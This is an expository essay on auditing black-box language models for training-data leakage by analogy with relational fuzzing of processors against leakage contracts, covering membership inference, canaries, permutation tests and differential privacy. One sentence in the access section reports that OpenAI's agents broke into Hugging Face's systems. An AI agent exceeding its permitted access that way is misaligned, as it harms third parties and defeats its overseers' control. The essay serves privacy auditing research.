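# Relational fuzzing against leakage contracts as an audit of black-box AI models for training-data leakage

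## Two kinds of leak and the idea of testing in pairs

Relational fuzzing against a leakage contract is a method for finding leaks of secret data in computer processors. A leakage contract is a written statement of what information a system may reveal to an observer; revealing anything more is a violation. The tester generates many random programs and inputs, then runs each program on the processor with pairs of inputs that should look the same to an observer if the contract holds. If an observer can tell the two runs apart, the processor has violated the contract. The tester doesn't need to see the chip's internals, which manufacturers rarely publish in enough detail.

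Large language models raise a similar problem. Companies train them on large collections of text, some of it private or copyrighted, and most outsiders can only send a model text and read its replies. It is an open question whether an auditor could test such a model for leaks of its training data the way researchers test a chip. The answer depends on what a tester can vary and observe in a model and in a chip. Research on the two has developed largely separately, with different tests and vocabulary.

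### A leak through the clock

A side channel leaks information through how a computation runs, rather than through its intended result. *Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) gives a simple example in which a program checks a secret yes-or-no value, then waits one second if the value is yes and 100 seconds if it is no. Anyone who times the program can learn the secret without reading any output. No chip design can prevent this leak, because the program itself makes the wait depend on the secret.

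Most side channels depend on the chip as well. Another of Reineke's programs multiplies an input by a secret number. Some processors finish early when one factor is zero, so the running time reveals something about the secret. On a processor without this shortcut, the same program can be safe. Information can also leak through the cache, a small, fast store where the processor keeps recently used data. Fetching from the cache takes a few cycles, while fetching from main memory may take hundreds. An observer who shares the cache can therefore work out which addresses another program has touched, though *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (2026) points out that this doesn't reveal the values stored there. It still leaks information about a secret if the address depends on it. In Reineke's example, on a machine that caches memory in blocks of 32 bytes, the observer can recover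 all of the address except its last five bits.

Programmers cannot guard against shortcuts that nobody has documented, so leakage contracts specify what a chip may leak. In an example Reineke gives in ordinary language, every multiplication may leak its second operand, and every memory access may leak its address. Under that contract, programmers are responsible for keeping secrets out of the second operand, but a leak of the first operand is a fault in the chip.

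### A leak through the text

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to raise the probability of each token in the training text given the tokens before it. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes how a trained model generates text. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. Software turns the scores into probabilities, usually discards all but the most likely tokens, and draws one of the remaining tokens at random. The new token joins the text and the process repeats. In greedy decoding, the software keeps only the single most likely token each time, so the same prompt should give the same reply.

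Training of this kind raises the probability of the training text and of similar text. Sometimes it raises the probability of a particular passage so much that the model can reproduce it nearly word for word, which researchers call memorisation. Passages that occur many times in the data are especially prone to it. Training for too long is not the only cause. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021) note in *Survey*, a review of leakage from machine-learning models, that memorisation can occur while a model is still improving on text outside its training set.

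Two sorts of leak follow. Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training data. Membership inference means deciding from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in that data, and it can do harm even if the model never prints the record. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a systematic account of such attacks, give the example of a model trained on the clinical records of patients with an infection: to learn that someone's record was in the training set is to learn the diagnosis. Many membership tests rely on the average log-likelihood of a text, which *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026) defines as

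$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{\log p(x_1) + \log p(x_2 \mid x_1) + \dots + \log p(x_L \mid x_1, \dots, x_{L-1})}{L},$$

where L is the number of tokens in the text x and each term on the top line is the logarithm of the probability p that the model gives to one token after all the earlier ones. The test flags the text as a member if the score passes a threshold. The trouble is that a bland, predictable sentence scores well whether or not it was in the training data. What the tester would really like to have is the score from a model trained in the same way without that sentence.

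Liu and colleagues prove that a limit on extraction does not, in general, limit membership inference, or the reverse. A model may readily reproduce a famous passage even though any one copy of it in the training data made little difference. A single record may also multiply the probability of an obscure passage many times over and still leave it too small for the passage ever to appear. Comparing a model trained with a record to one trained without it therefore tests membership leakage directly, but gives only loose evidence about what the model will output.

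Researchers often measure leakage with canaries, which are made-up records that they put into the training data and later try to detect. Feng and Stiller (2026), in *Checking Leakage Witnesses versus Certifying Bounded Non-Leakage*, fine-tuned models on planted secrets and then recorded the reply to every prompt in a fixed set of 4,096. In 30 combinations of secret and model state, at least one prompt brought the secret out. An auditor who had tried 256 of the prompts at random would have found no leak in about 41% of those combinations, so a clean result from a small audit is weak evidence that a model doesn't leak. Feng and Stiller checked each reply separately for the secret, which works when the tester knows exactly what to look for and the leak is the secret itself.

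### Changing only the secret

A tester cannot tell from one run whether the program with the clock leaks its secret. If it finishes after 100 seconds, the tester still needs to know how long it would have taken with the other secret. So the tester runs it twice, changing only the secret, and checks whether an observer could tell the runs apart. This is a relational test because it compares two or more runs with each other, while an ordinary test compares one run with an expected answer. It tests for noninterference, which means that changing the secret changes nothing the observer can see. *Model checking of hyperproperties for high-level relational models* (2025) states noninterference as a relation between runs (any two with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs) and explains that a checker that examines each run separately cannot test it.

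Real chips constantly fail strict noninterference. Cached addresses, for example, are a known leak that the contract allows. The processor tester therefore compares only runs that the contract treats as equal. *Revizor* (2021) presented a tool that does this for commercial processors as black boxes. For each run, it collects a contract trace, which lists the observations the contract permits, and a hardware trace, which records what an observer measures through a side channel such as the cache. *Hide and Seek with Spectres* (2023) describes a counterexample as two inputs with the same contract trace but different hardware traces. Two random inputs may well have different contract traces, which would make the comparison useless. In *AMuLeT* (2025), the tool avoids this by taking an existing input, keeping the parts that influence the contract trace, and randomising the rest.

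The same roles exist for a language model, with other things filling them.

| | Processor | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Secret | A value that the contract does not allow to leak | A record in the training data |
| Observer | Another program on the chip, or anyone who can time the run | Anyone who can send the model text |
| Observation | Running time, or traces left in the cache | The reply, sometimes with token probabilities |
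| How to change the secret | Write another value and run again | Train a second model without the record |

The analogy fits less well in the last row. A processor tester can change the secret between runs, but a language model takes in its secret during training. Changing it requires paired models, trained alike except that only one saw a given record, and an outsider cannot produce these for a commercial model. The observation is also harder to handle. Running time is a by-product of the computation, whereas a model's reply is what the user asked for, so a contract would have to separate permitted from forbidden information within the same text. And because software draws the tokens at random, two replies will usually differ even when the secret is unchanged, so the tester has to compare how often different replies occur over many runs.

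Pairing is easy again when the secret is in the prompt, and one experiment shows that even unrelated output can reveal it. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) gave a model a four-digit PIN, told it to keep the PIN secret, and asked for a list of random even numbers. From a single list, they could tell which of four PINs was present, or that none was, 77.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Accuracy stayed above 73% after they removed lists containing the PIN or anything close to it. When they asked for numbers from 1 to 10 instead, the lists were nearly identical and accuracy fell to chance, so the leak depends on replies that have some room to vary. The researchers had the model's weights, however, and could calculate how probable each list was under each candidate PIN. The experiment did not directly test leakage of training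 data.

### What an auditor can reach

Salem and colleagues use the common labels for access. A white-box tester has the model itself, including its weights. A black-box tester can send inputs and read outputs but not see the internals, and grey-box access is anything in between. Because papers use "grey-box" differently, it is safer to state what the auditor can access. Jegorova and colleagues applied the term to a tester who can read a model's intermediate layers, while *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) applies it to a firm that has a product's logs and system prompts but not the underlying model.

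An auditor who has a model's weights can compute the probability the model assigns to any text. Token probabilities supplied through a company's interface give part of this information, but many companies limit them. Liu and colleagues reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Google's Gemini returned probabilities for the 20 most likely tokens, Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service for five, and GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude for none, so an auditor of those last two has only the generated text. *Membership Inference on LLMs in the Wild* (2026) observes that many membership tests cannot run on models that withhold these probabilities, and that research has shifted towards tests that need only generated text.

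*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to training data, source code and custom fine-tuning "outside-the-box" and treats it as separate from the scale that runs from black-box to white-box access. An auditor can have all of a model's weights without knowing what data it was trained on. Control of the training data is probably the most important kind of access for testing in pairs, because it determines whether anyone can change the secret.

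More access does not always improve an audit. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks as auditors and gave them increasing access to the model: first the reply, then the word probabilities, then the hidden layers from the output inward. Access to the hidden layer nearest the output was crucial for detecting lies by four large language models. For measuring the fairness of small classifiers, extra queries and computing power mattered more than access. The paper did not test for training-data leakage, so how these resources trade off in a leakage audit remains unmeasured. In practice, outsiders may get little access. The paper reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three outside researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in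 advance, and they could not query the main model involved.

### Work between the two fields

A few people have worked on both kinds of leak. Boris Köpf is the clearest case. His Microsoft profile, *Boris Köpf*, describes research on tracking information flow "in microarchitecture and machine learning systems", and Microsoft's *News & features* lists an article on Revizor by Köpf and Oleksii Oleksenko. Köpf is also one of Salem's co-authors. One of the attacks they define is already a paired test. The adversary chooses two datasets that differ in, for example, one record, a model is trained on one of them, and the adversary must say which. Giovanni Cherubin, another co-author, has a background in estimating information leakage and in traffic analysis on anonymity networks, according to a Microsoft profile.

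Köpf had a hand in the most direct transfer of ideas as well. Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, define noninterference for a system that answers queries from a group of users. Take two datasets, D and D′, that agree on every document the whole group may read. The system f satisfies noninterference if, for every such pair, every query x and every set of possible answers S,

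$$\Pr[f(x, D, U) \in S] = \Pr[f(x, D', U) \in S],$$

where U is the group. Wutschitz and colleagues use this definition to choose between designs. A separate model for each group meets it, and so does a model that looks up only permitted documents when it answers. One model fine-tuned on everybody's documents does not. They build systems to satisfy the property and do not search existing ones for violations.

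No published work appears to fuzz a language model against a leakage contract. The closest work tests software for differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much one record can change the distribution of a computation's results. In *Detecting Violations of Differential Privacy*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2018) built the first counterexample generator for this guarantee. Their tool takes the limit a program is supposed to meet, generates pairs of small inputs that correspond to databases one record apart, and runs the program many times on each input. It looks for a set of outputs that occurs more often for one input than the limit allows, then repeats the comparison on fresh runs, since the best of many candidate sets may have exceeded the limit by chance. The tool found counterexamples within seconds for every faulty algorithm they tried, but it can miss violations that occur with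 extremely small probability.

Later papers added detail to the method. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) describes the same search and warns that it requires running a mechanism millions of times. *DP-Auditorium* (2023) lists random generation as one way to find the pairs. Because this method checks a declared limit by comparing outputs on random pairs, it is effectively relational fuzzing, although it isn't called that. However, the programs under test take little compute to rerun on another dataset, whereas a language model would have to be retrained for each one.

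In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) come even closer to holding everything but the secret fixed. They run privacy software on two datasets that differ in one person's data and give both runs identical randomness. In the second run, they also replay the first run's outputs from the components that add the protective noise. Any later step that is supposed to be independent of the data should then behave identically in both runs, and if it does not, data has leaked into it. The tool also compares the influence the programmer declared for one record with the influence it measures. It found 13 violations in 12 open-source libraries. The method requires access to the code. Cebere and colleagues chose it because they consider black-box testing of complex software statistically intractable in many cases, with outputs so varied that telling two distributions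 apart takes a prohibitive number of samples. They also note that even a successful black-box test does not locate the fault.

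## What a leakage contract promises and what a black-box test can prove

A tester who compares runs in pairs needs an exact rule for which pairs should look alike. *Hardware-Software Contracts for Secure Speculation* (Guarnieri, Köpf and colleagues, 2020) gave one for processors, based on a distinction between two parts of a machine's state. The architectural state is the part a programmer works with, which consists of the memory and the registers that hold the numbers currently in use. The programmer cannot see the microarchitectural state, which includes the contents of the caches and the predictors that guess what a program will do next. On a chip that works correctly, the architectural state alone determines a program's results, but the microarchitectural state also affects how long the program takes.

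### Equal contract traces, equal attacker traces

A contract trace depends only on the program and the architectural state. A tester produces it by stepping through the program one instruction at a time, usually in an emulator, and recording what each instruction may reveal under the contract. The attacker trace is the observer's record of the real machine. Reineke defines it as everything the observer can see in each clock cycle, such as whether an instruction has just finished. It is an idealised hardware trace, free of measurement noise.

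Let C(p, a) be the contract trace of program p from architectural state a, and let A(p, a, h) be the attacker trace when the hidden state is h. The processor satisfies the contract if, for every program p, every two architectural states a and a′, and every hidden state h,

$$C(p, a) = C(p, a') \;\Rightarrow\; A(p, a, h) = A(p, a', h).$$

Under a leakage contract, if two runs start from the same hidden state and have equal contract traces, their attacker traces must also be equal. The shared starting state matters because a run whose data is already in the cache finishes sooner than one whose data isn't, whatever the secret is.

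Whether a chip satisfies a leakage contract also depends on what the attacker can observe. Reineke distinguishes three kinds of attacker: those who can only time a whole program, perhaps over a network; those who share the hardware and can probe its caches; and those who can follow the run continuously. A chip might satisfy a contract against the first kind and violate it against the second. An audit of a language model would also have to specify what the attacker can see, because token probabilities reveal more than the reply alone.

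The definition requires that an attacker can't distinguish runs with the same contract trace. It never compares a contract trace directly with an attacker trace, and Microsoft's *Contracts*, a documentation page for its testing tool Revizor, explains why the two need not match. The contract may expose complete memory addresses while the cache reveals only roughly where the data lay. Contracts overestimate leakage on purpose so that they stay valid when the exact conditions for a leak are unknown. A test against such a contract therefore won't report leakage that falls within the overestimate.

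Microsoft divides a contract into two kinds of clause. An observation clause lists what an instruction exposes, such as the address of every memory read. An execution clause describes how the chip's optimisations change which instructions run. The important case is speculative execution, in which a processor predicts which way a program will branch and starts running that path before the branch condition has been computed. If the prediction is wrong, the processor undoes the results, but the cache still holds what the abandoned path fetched, which Spectre-type attacks exploit.

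*Primer* (Oleksenko, 2025) shows how much the execution clause can matter. In its example, a program reads an array element at a public position, and reads a second element, at a secret position, only if the first value is below 10. When the first value is 10, the program should skip the second read. Under a contract without speculation, the trace then contains only the address of the public element, whatever the secret is. Under a contract whose execution clause sends every branch the wrong way first, the trace also contains the address at the secret position. The program is therefore safe under the first contract and leaks under the second, even though their observation clauses are identical.

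### A processor that divides

Reineke works through the definition on a toy processor with two instructions. One puts a constant into a register and takes one cycle. The other divides the number in one register by the number in another. Division takes 32 cycles, or one cycle if the divisor is 0 or 1. The observer sees in each cycle whether an instruction finishes.

Reineke builds contracts from atoms, each of which pairs a kind of instruction with something that instruction may reveal. In this example, one atom exposes the constant that a load instruction loads, and two others expose the dividend and the divisor of a division. If a program loads 6 and 7 and then divides the first by the second, its trace under a contract with all three atoms is constant 6, then constant 7, then dividend 6 and divisor 7.

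The processor satisfies a contract that exposes only the divisor. If two runs of a program use the same divisors throughout, every division takes equally long in both, and nothing else affects the timing. But the contract allows more leakage than the chip produces. Dividing by 7 and dividing by 42 both take 32 cycles, so the observer can't tell them apart, although their contract traces differ. Reineke tightens the contract to expose only whether the divisor is 0 or 1. The processor also satisfies this version, which describes exactly what the observer can learn from a division.

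The processor violates a contract that exposes constants and dividends but not divisors. A program with a single division instruction, run on two inputs, proves this. The dividend is 0 in both runs, but the divisor is 0 in one and 42 in the other, so one division takes 1 cycle and the other takes 32.

| The contract exposes | Trace with divisor 0 (1 cycle) | Trace with divisor 42 (32 cycles) | Result for this pair |
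|---|---|---|---|
| The divisor | 0 | 42 | Traces differ, so the contract permits the difference in time |
| Whether the divisor is 0 or 1 | Yes | No | Traces differ, so the contract permits the difference in time |
| Constants and dividends | 0 | 0 | Traces agree but times differ: a violation |

A difference in timing is a violation only if a written contract forbids it, so the same pair of runs complies with two of the contracts and violates the third.

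### Stronger and weaker contracts

One contract is stronger than another if it allows less to leak. Guarnieri and colleagues call contract C₁ stronger than C₂ if any two runs of a program with equal traces under C₂ also have equal traces under C₁. The strongest contract exposes nothing, and only an ideal chip without side channels would satisfy it. The weakest exposes the entire architectural state and therefore protects nothing. Removing an atom from a contract makes it stronger unless the remaining atoms already expose the same information, in which case its strength stays the same.

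A processor that satisfies a contract also satisfies every weaker one. The toy processor, for example, satisfies the contract that exposes the whole divisor because it satisfies the stronger one. Old software written to be safe under a weak contract therefore stays safe on a new chip that satisfies a stronger one. Some contracts cannot be ranked against each other, such as one that exposes only dividends and one that exposes only divisors.

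The ordering makes some contracts easy to satisfy. A manufacturer could publish a contract that permits nearly all leakage, and its chip would pass any test against it. A clean result therefore means more when the contract is stricter, and the same would be true of a contract for a model.

### Dividing the work between chip maker and programmer

Guarnieri and colleagues describe a division of responsibility in which neither the chip maker nor the programmer has to study the other's work. The chip maker must ensure that the processor leaks nothing beyond what the contract allows, and the programmer must ensure that no secret affects the contract trace.

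The programmer's half is a form of noninterference. It requires that any two starting states of a program that differ only in private data give equal contract traces. On a processor that satisfies the contract, equal contract traces give equal attacker traces, provided that the hidden state is the same at the start. Changing the private data then changes nothing the attacker can see on the real machine. The programmer can therefore check the program against a simple written model without examining the processor.

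For example, under the toy processor's contract that exposes the divisor, a program that loads the constant 7 and then divides a secret number by it is safe, because the divisor in the contract trace is always 7. A program that divides by whatever is already in the register is safe only if the register's value is public.

Cryptographers have long used constant-time programming, in which secrets must not affect which branch a program takes or which address it reads. This discipline corresponds to a contract without speculation. Guarnieri and colleagues show that modern speculative processors violate that contract, so code can follow the rules and still leak. They analysed four small programs, all secure under the contract without speculation. All four failed under a weaker contract that also exposes the addresses and branches on wrongly guessed paths, but passed once the compiler had inserted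 barriers, instructions that stop the processor from guessing ahead. Real chips can meet the weaker contract, but it leaves the programmer to put in the barriers, which slow the program.

A chip can satisfy a contract that is useless for a particular job. Several proposed hardware defences guarantee only that data stays secret if the program never loads it on its correct execution path. That guarantee suits a web browser, which has to confine untrusted code to its own region of memory. It does not help cryptographic programs, which have to load their secret keys to use them.

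Chip makers have begun to publish guarantees that resemble leakage contracts. Arm and Intel both offer modes in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they work on. Reineke points out that these guarantees still allow timing differences caused by speculation, and considers it an open question how to state them precisely as leakage contracts.

### One pair refutes, no number of passes proves

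Some rules can be judged one run at a time. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) gives the example of a system that may not write to the network after reading a file. The record of a single run is enough to tell whether that run broke the rule. Noninterference, which takes at least two runs to test, belongs to a wider class of requirements on the whole set of a system's runs, which the paper calls hyperproperties. A requirement on average response time over all runs is another example, since one slow run doesn't determine the average.

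Contract satisfaction is a hyperproperty over pairs of runs. It holds when every pair with equal contract traces also has equal attacker traces, so one violating pair refutes it. The tester doesn't need to explain the mechanism or show that anyone could exploit it, but needs to be confident that both runs started from the same hidden state and that the difference is not noise.

Passing tests can't prove that a contract holds, because the definition covers every program, every pair of inputs and every hidden state. Oleksenko describes a password checker that stops at the first wrong letter, so its running time reveals how much of a guess is right. A repaired version always continues to the end of the guess or the password, whichever is shorter, but it still leaks the password's length. With a six-letter guess, it goes through its loop once if the password has one letter and three times if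 it has three. A tester who compared only passwords of equal length would miss this leak, however many they tried.

Choosing inputs at random helps find leaks that nobody has thought of, but it can miss rare ones. The toy processor uses 32-bit numbers, so there are about 4.3 billion possible divisors, and a pair of inputs exposes its contract violation only if exactly one of the two divisors is 0 or 1. If both divisors were picked uniformly at random, this would happen in about one pair in 1.07 billion. A million clean results would therefore be unsurprising even though the processor violates its contract.

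Only a proof can establish the general claim, and a proof requires the design. Reineke reports that researchers have proved contract satisfaction for a few fairly simple open-source processors, but that their methods don't yet scale to complex commercial ones, whose designs are closed to outsiders in any case. Reineke and two colleagues instead inferred a contract for an open-source chip from a large set of automatically generated tests, but they observed only finitely many runs, so nothing guarantees that the contract covers every leak.

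Random outputs complicate the comparison further. Clarkson and Schneider describe a system that unpredictably outputs 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. The set of possible outputs is the same whatever the secret is, so the system satisfies a rule that compares only possible outputs. But if it chooses each option a third of the time, it outputs 1 two-thirds of the time when the secret is 1 and one-third of the time when the secret is 0. An observer who collects enough outputs will learn the secret. For a language model, a rule about which replies are possible would therefore be too weak, and a single pair of differing replies does not prove a violation.

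### When nobody can reset the system

A chip tester can try to return the processor to the same state before the second run. In *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments*, Tschantz, Datta and colleagues (2014) studied a case where the analyst cannot do this. They examined whether a visitor's behaviour on some websites affected the advertisements Google showed on others. The analyst has no access to the advertising system's code, cannot see or set its internal state, controls only some of its inputs and sees only some of its outputs. The first run may also have changed the system by the time the second begins.

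They prove that a black-box test can't establish with certainty that a system leaks or that it doesn't, even if the system has no randomness. Suppose an analyst feeds in some inputs, watches the outputs and concludes that secret information has reached them. Another system could play back exactly those outputs in the same order, whatever anyone feeds it. No information flows through that system, yet the analyst would see the same outputs and reach the same conclusion. So any black-box method that ever reports a leak will report one wrongly for some system. The analyst can't be certain that a system is free of leaks either, because another system could behave identically on the inputs the analyst tried and still react to a secret input the analyst did not try.

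The argument about playback fails if the tester can reset the system. A playback machine returned to its starting state would restart its recording and give the same outputs in both runs. So if a system without randomness is reset between runs and only the secret changes, different outputs prove a leak. Resetting doesn't show what the system would do on untried inputs, however, so the processor tester can prove that a violation exists but can't prove that none does.

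A commercial language model falls between the chip and the advertising system. Its weights normally stay the same between questions, and starting a new conversation usually clears the previous one. But the company can change the model or the software around it without notice, and the auditor cannot set the secret if it is a record in the training data.

Tschantz and colleagues give up certainty and look for statistical evidence. Under their probabilistic version of noninterference, changing the secret must not change the probability of any visible output. They prove that a system violates this requirement exactly when the secret input has a causal effect on the visible outputs while the other inputs stay fixed. An experimenter can therefore test for a leak the same way one tests whether a drug works, with a randomized experiment. The experimenter assigns the secret at random to some units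 and not to others, treats all of them alike otherwise, and compares the results.

To judge whether a difference could be due to chance, they recommend a permutation test. The experimenter chooses a statistic s that should be large if there is a leak, such as the difference between the two groups' averages. If the secret has no effect, the group labels are arbitrary, and shuffling them should give values about as large as the real one. For n units with responses y, the p-value is

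$$p = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \mathbf{1}\big[s(\pi(y)) \ge s(y)\big],$$

where π runs over all n! ways of reordering the responses and the bracket counts 1 when the shuffled value is at least as large as the real one. A small p means that chance alone would rarely produce so large a difference. The test needs no model of how the system works, which is why it suits a black box.

They tried it with ten automated browsers per run. A script picked five at random to visit websites about cars while the other five idled, and then each of the ten collected up to 50 advertisements from the same news page. The statistic was the number of advertisements with car-related words in one group minus the number in the other. There are 252 ways to divide ten browsers into two groups of five, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/252, or about 0.004. In 13 of the 20 runs, the real grouping gave the largest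 difference of all 252, and 18 runs were significant at the 5% level.

The results depended heavily on the choice of statistic. When they recorded only whether each browser had seen any car advertisement, none of the same 20 runs was significant. An auditor who measures the wrong feature of the output can therefore miss a clear leak. They also found an effect in 18 runs with a general measure of how similar the two groups' advertisements were, which used no car-related words. This is encouraging for a tester who doesn't know in advance what form a leak will take.

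The chi-squared test erred in the other direction, by finding effects that weren't there. Applied to individual advertisements, it found an effect in all 20 runs, but it also found one in 12 of 20 runs that compared two groups of idle browsers. The permutation tests gave one false alarm each in that comparison, as expected at the 5% level. The chi-squared test assumes that the observations are independent, and they were not. In another experiment, five browsers that each ran alone saw 37 different advertisements between them, while five that each ran beside seven others saw only 25. Replies from one language model also come from a single trained system, so collecting many of them doesn't amount to running many independent trials of whether a record was in the training data.

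Fuzzing also raises the risk of false alarms, because a campaign may run thousands of comparisons. Tschantz and colleagues warn that an experimenter who runs several tests and reports only the lowest p-value will find effects that don't exist. At the 5% significance level, 10,000 comparisons on a system with no leak would produce about 500 false alarms, so the tester needs a much stricter threshold or a fresh test of every suspicious pair.

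A positive result also doesn't show where the leak is. Google might pass information about a visitor to an advertiser, who then places a different bid, and the experiment would detect a flow through both companies together. Similarly, an experiment on a chatbot tests the model along with any filters, stored instructions and search tools around it.

Some evidence doesn't need a control group. Mapmakers have put invented streets on their maps, because a rival's map that shows the same street is almost certainly a copy. Tschantz and colleagues treat this as an extreme case of the permutation test, in which the p-value is the chance that the marker would appear anyway. That chance has to be small for the evidence to be strong. Among the 397,361 advertisements they collected, 2,028 mentioned New York, so an advertisement for New York is weak evidence that Google used the location in somebody's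 profile. Only 30 contained any of four words for gay and lesbian people, so such an advertisement is stronger evidence. The same reasoning applies to a canary in a model's training data. A long random number makes a better canary than a plausible sentence because it is less likely to appear by chance.

No version of these experiments can show that a leak is absent. The permutation test assumes noninterference and can only measure evidence against it. Outsiders who test software for differential privacy face the same limit. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that showing noninterference would require either examining every possible statistic on every possible sequence of inputs or building a theory of how the system operates and proving noninterference within it.

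## Formal and legal limits on what a model may reveal of its training data

A leakage contract for a language model would have to state how much an observer may learn about the training data. No provider appears to have published one under that name, but computer scientists, regulators and companies have written several statements that might serve as one, of which differential privacy is the most precise.

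### How far one record can shift the result

Training involves chance, so training twice on the same data usually gives two different models. Let T(D) be the model that a training procedure T produces from a dataset D. The procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[T(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon} \, \Pr[T(D') \in S] + \delta,$$

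where e is about 2.718. The parameter ε limits the ratio between the two probabilities, and δ allows a small excess on top. Gilbert and McMillan (2018), in *Property Testing for Differential Privacy*, describe δ as the probability that privacy fails. In their example, a program normally outputs 0 but with probability δ outputs something that identifies the whole database. It satisfies the definition with ε = 0. They think of δ as extremely small, around 10⁻⁸, and of ε as about 0.1, though a larger ε still means something. When δ is zero, the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

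The definition limits every possible membership test at once. Suppose a tester examines the trained model by some method and then declares whether a particular record was in the data. Let S be the set of models for which the tester answers yes. If D contains the record and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the test's true positive rate over repeated training runs, and the one on the right is its false positive rate. So

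$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta.$$

If a model is trained with differential privacy at ε = 1 and a negligible δ, a test that wrongly flags 5% of non-members can catch at most about 13.6% of members. This limit holds even if the tester reads every weight, sends any number of prompts and knows every other record in the dataset, so it also applies to an outsider who sees only the model's replies.

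For a test that flags half of all non-members, the same formula gives a useless limit of 136%. A second limit comes from swapping the two datasets and looking at the models for which the tester answers no:

$$1 - \text{false positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times (1 - \text{true positive rate}) + \delta.$$

That test can then catch at most 81.6% of members. The table gives whichever limit is tighter, with δ ignored.

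| ε | Most members a test can catch if it wrongly flags 5% of non-members | If it wrongly flags 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.5% | 0.11% |
| 1 | 13.6% | 0.27% |
| 2 | 36.9% | 0.74% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

These are upper bounds, and a real test may perform far below them. But if a provider declared ε = 8, almost no membership test result could contradict that claim.

Like a processor contract, differential privacy constrains pairs of runs, in this case training runs on datasets that differ in one record. With ε and δ both at zero, it becomes the probabilistic form of noninterference, but then the model cannot learn anything from its data, because any dataset can be turned into any other by changing one record at a time, and if no single change alters the output distribution, neither does the whole series. A useful guarantee therefore has to permit some leakage, just as a processor contract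 permits addresses to leak.

Differential privacy limits how much an observer may learn about a record but not what kind of information, so a little may leak about anything in it, whether a name, a diagnosis or a turn of phrase. The toy processor's contract that exposes divisors instead lets an observer learn the entire divisor and nothing about the dividend. The differential privacy guarantee also applies to the training procedure, because its probabilities are taken over all the models that training might have produced. Two runs of the toy processor were enough to refute a contract, whereas a single finished model is only one draw from a distribution.

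### A guarantee for 1,024 tokens at a time

Google has declared such a guarantee for VaultGemma, a language model with one billion parameters whose weights anyone can download. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) state an ε of at most 2.0 and a δ of at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At each training step, the software caps how far any one example can move the weights and then adds random noise. By the inequality above, a test that wrongly flags 5% of the examples not used in training can catch at most about 37% of those that were.

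Each example here is a sequence of 1,024 tokens, rather than a document or a person. The software packs text into sequences of that length, so one sequence may hold several short documents, and a long document may span many sequences. The guarantee compares a dataset with a copy that has a blank in place of one sequence.

Repetition weakens the protection further. The training mixture could include the same document up to seven times, although for most sources the number was below three, and Sinha and colleagues count repeated sequences as separate units. Comparing training on all seven copies of a short text with training on none therefore requires applying the limit seven times, which raises the permitted ratio from e², about 7.4, to e¹⁴, about 1.2 million. Actual leakage may be much lower, but the limit no longer rules out a nearly perfect test of whether the text was in the training data.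 For a person whose details appear on thousands of web pages, the limit guarantees practically no protection.

The declared δ is tiny, but it applies to a dataset of thirteen trillion tokens, or about 12.7 billion sequences. A procedure that published each sequence in full with probability 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ would meet the declared limits and reveal 1.4 sequences on average. Training with added noise doesn't behave like this, so it is not a fair comparison with VaultGemma, but it shows how little the two limits specify about the form a leak would take.

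Sinha and colleagues also tested for memorisation directly. They took roughly a million samples from the training data, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and compared its continuation with the next 50, looking for exact matches and for near matches within an edit distance of 10%. They detected memorisation in all the earlier and later Gemma models trained without the guarantee, but none in VaultGemma. If the sample were a simple random one, zero matches in a million would put the true rate below about three in a million with 95% confidence.

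This is good evidence that VaultGemma rarely continues its training text word for word, but weak evidence that ε is at most 2. The guarantee predicts the result for text that occurs in only one sequence. If a model would almost never produce a continuation without training on that sequence, training on it can make the continuation at most 7.4 times as likely, plus δ. But a model with a much larger ε could also have passed, and the experiment had no second model trained without the samples.

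The guarantee came with a considerable loss of accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of factual quiz questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, against 39.8% for Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size and 6.0% for the larger GPT-2 model from 2019. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports FactScores, which measure how much of a model's generated text is factually correct. On science topics, VaultGemma averaged 39.5% and Gemma 3 averaged 50.4%. Privacy may not explain the whole gap, because VaultGemma used the older Gemma 2 training recipe.

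### How many runs it takes to check

VaultGemma's ε comes from a mathematical analysis of the training algorithm, so it holds only if the code follows that algorithm. The analysis assumes, for instance, that the software picks the sequences for each step at random in a particular way. Cebere and colleagues found 13 violations in 12 privacy libraries, which suggests such assumptions can fail in practice. An auditor would therefore like to check the guarantee from the outside.

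Gilbert and McMillan worked out how hard it is to test whether a program meets its declared guarantee. Their tester can choose a database, run the program on it as often as desired, and see the results. It must accept a program that meets the guarantee and reject one that misses it by more than a margin α, each with probability at least two-thirds.

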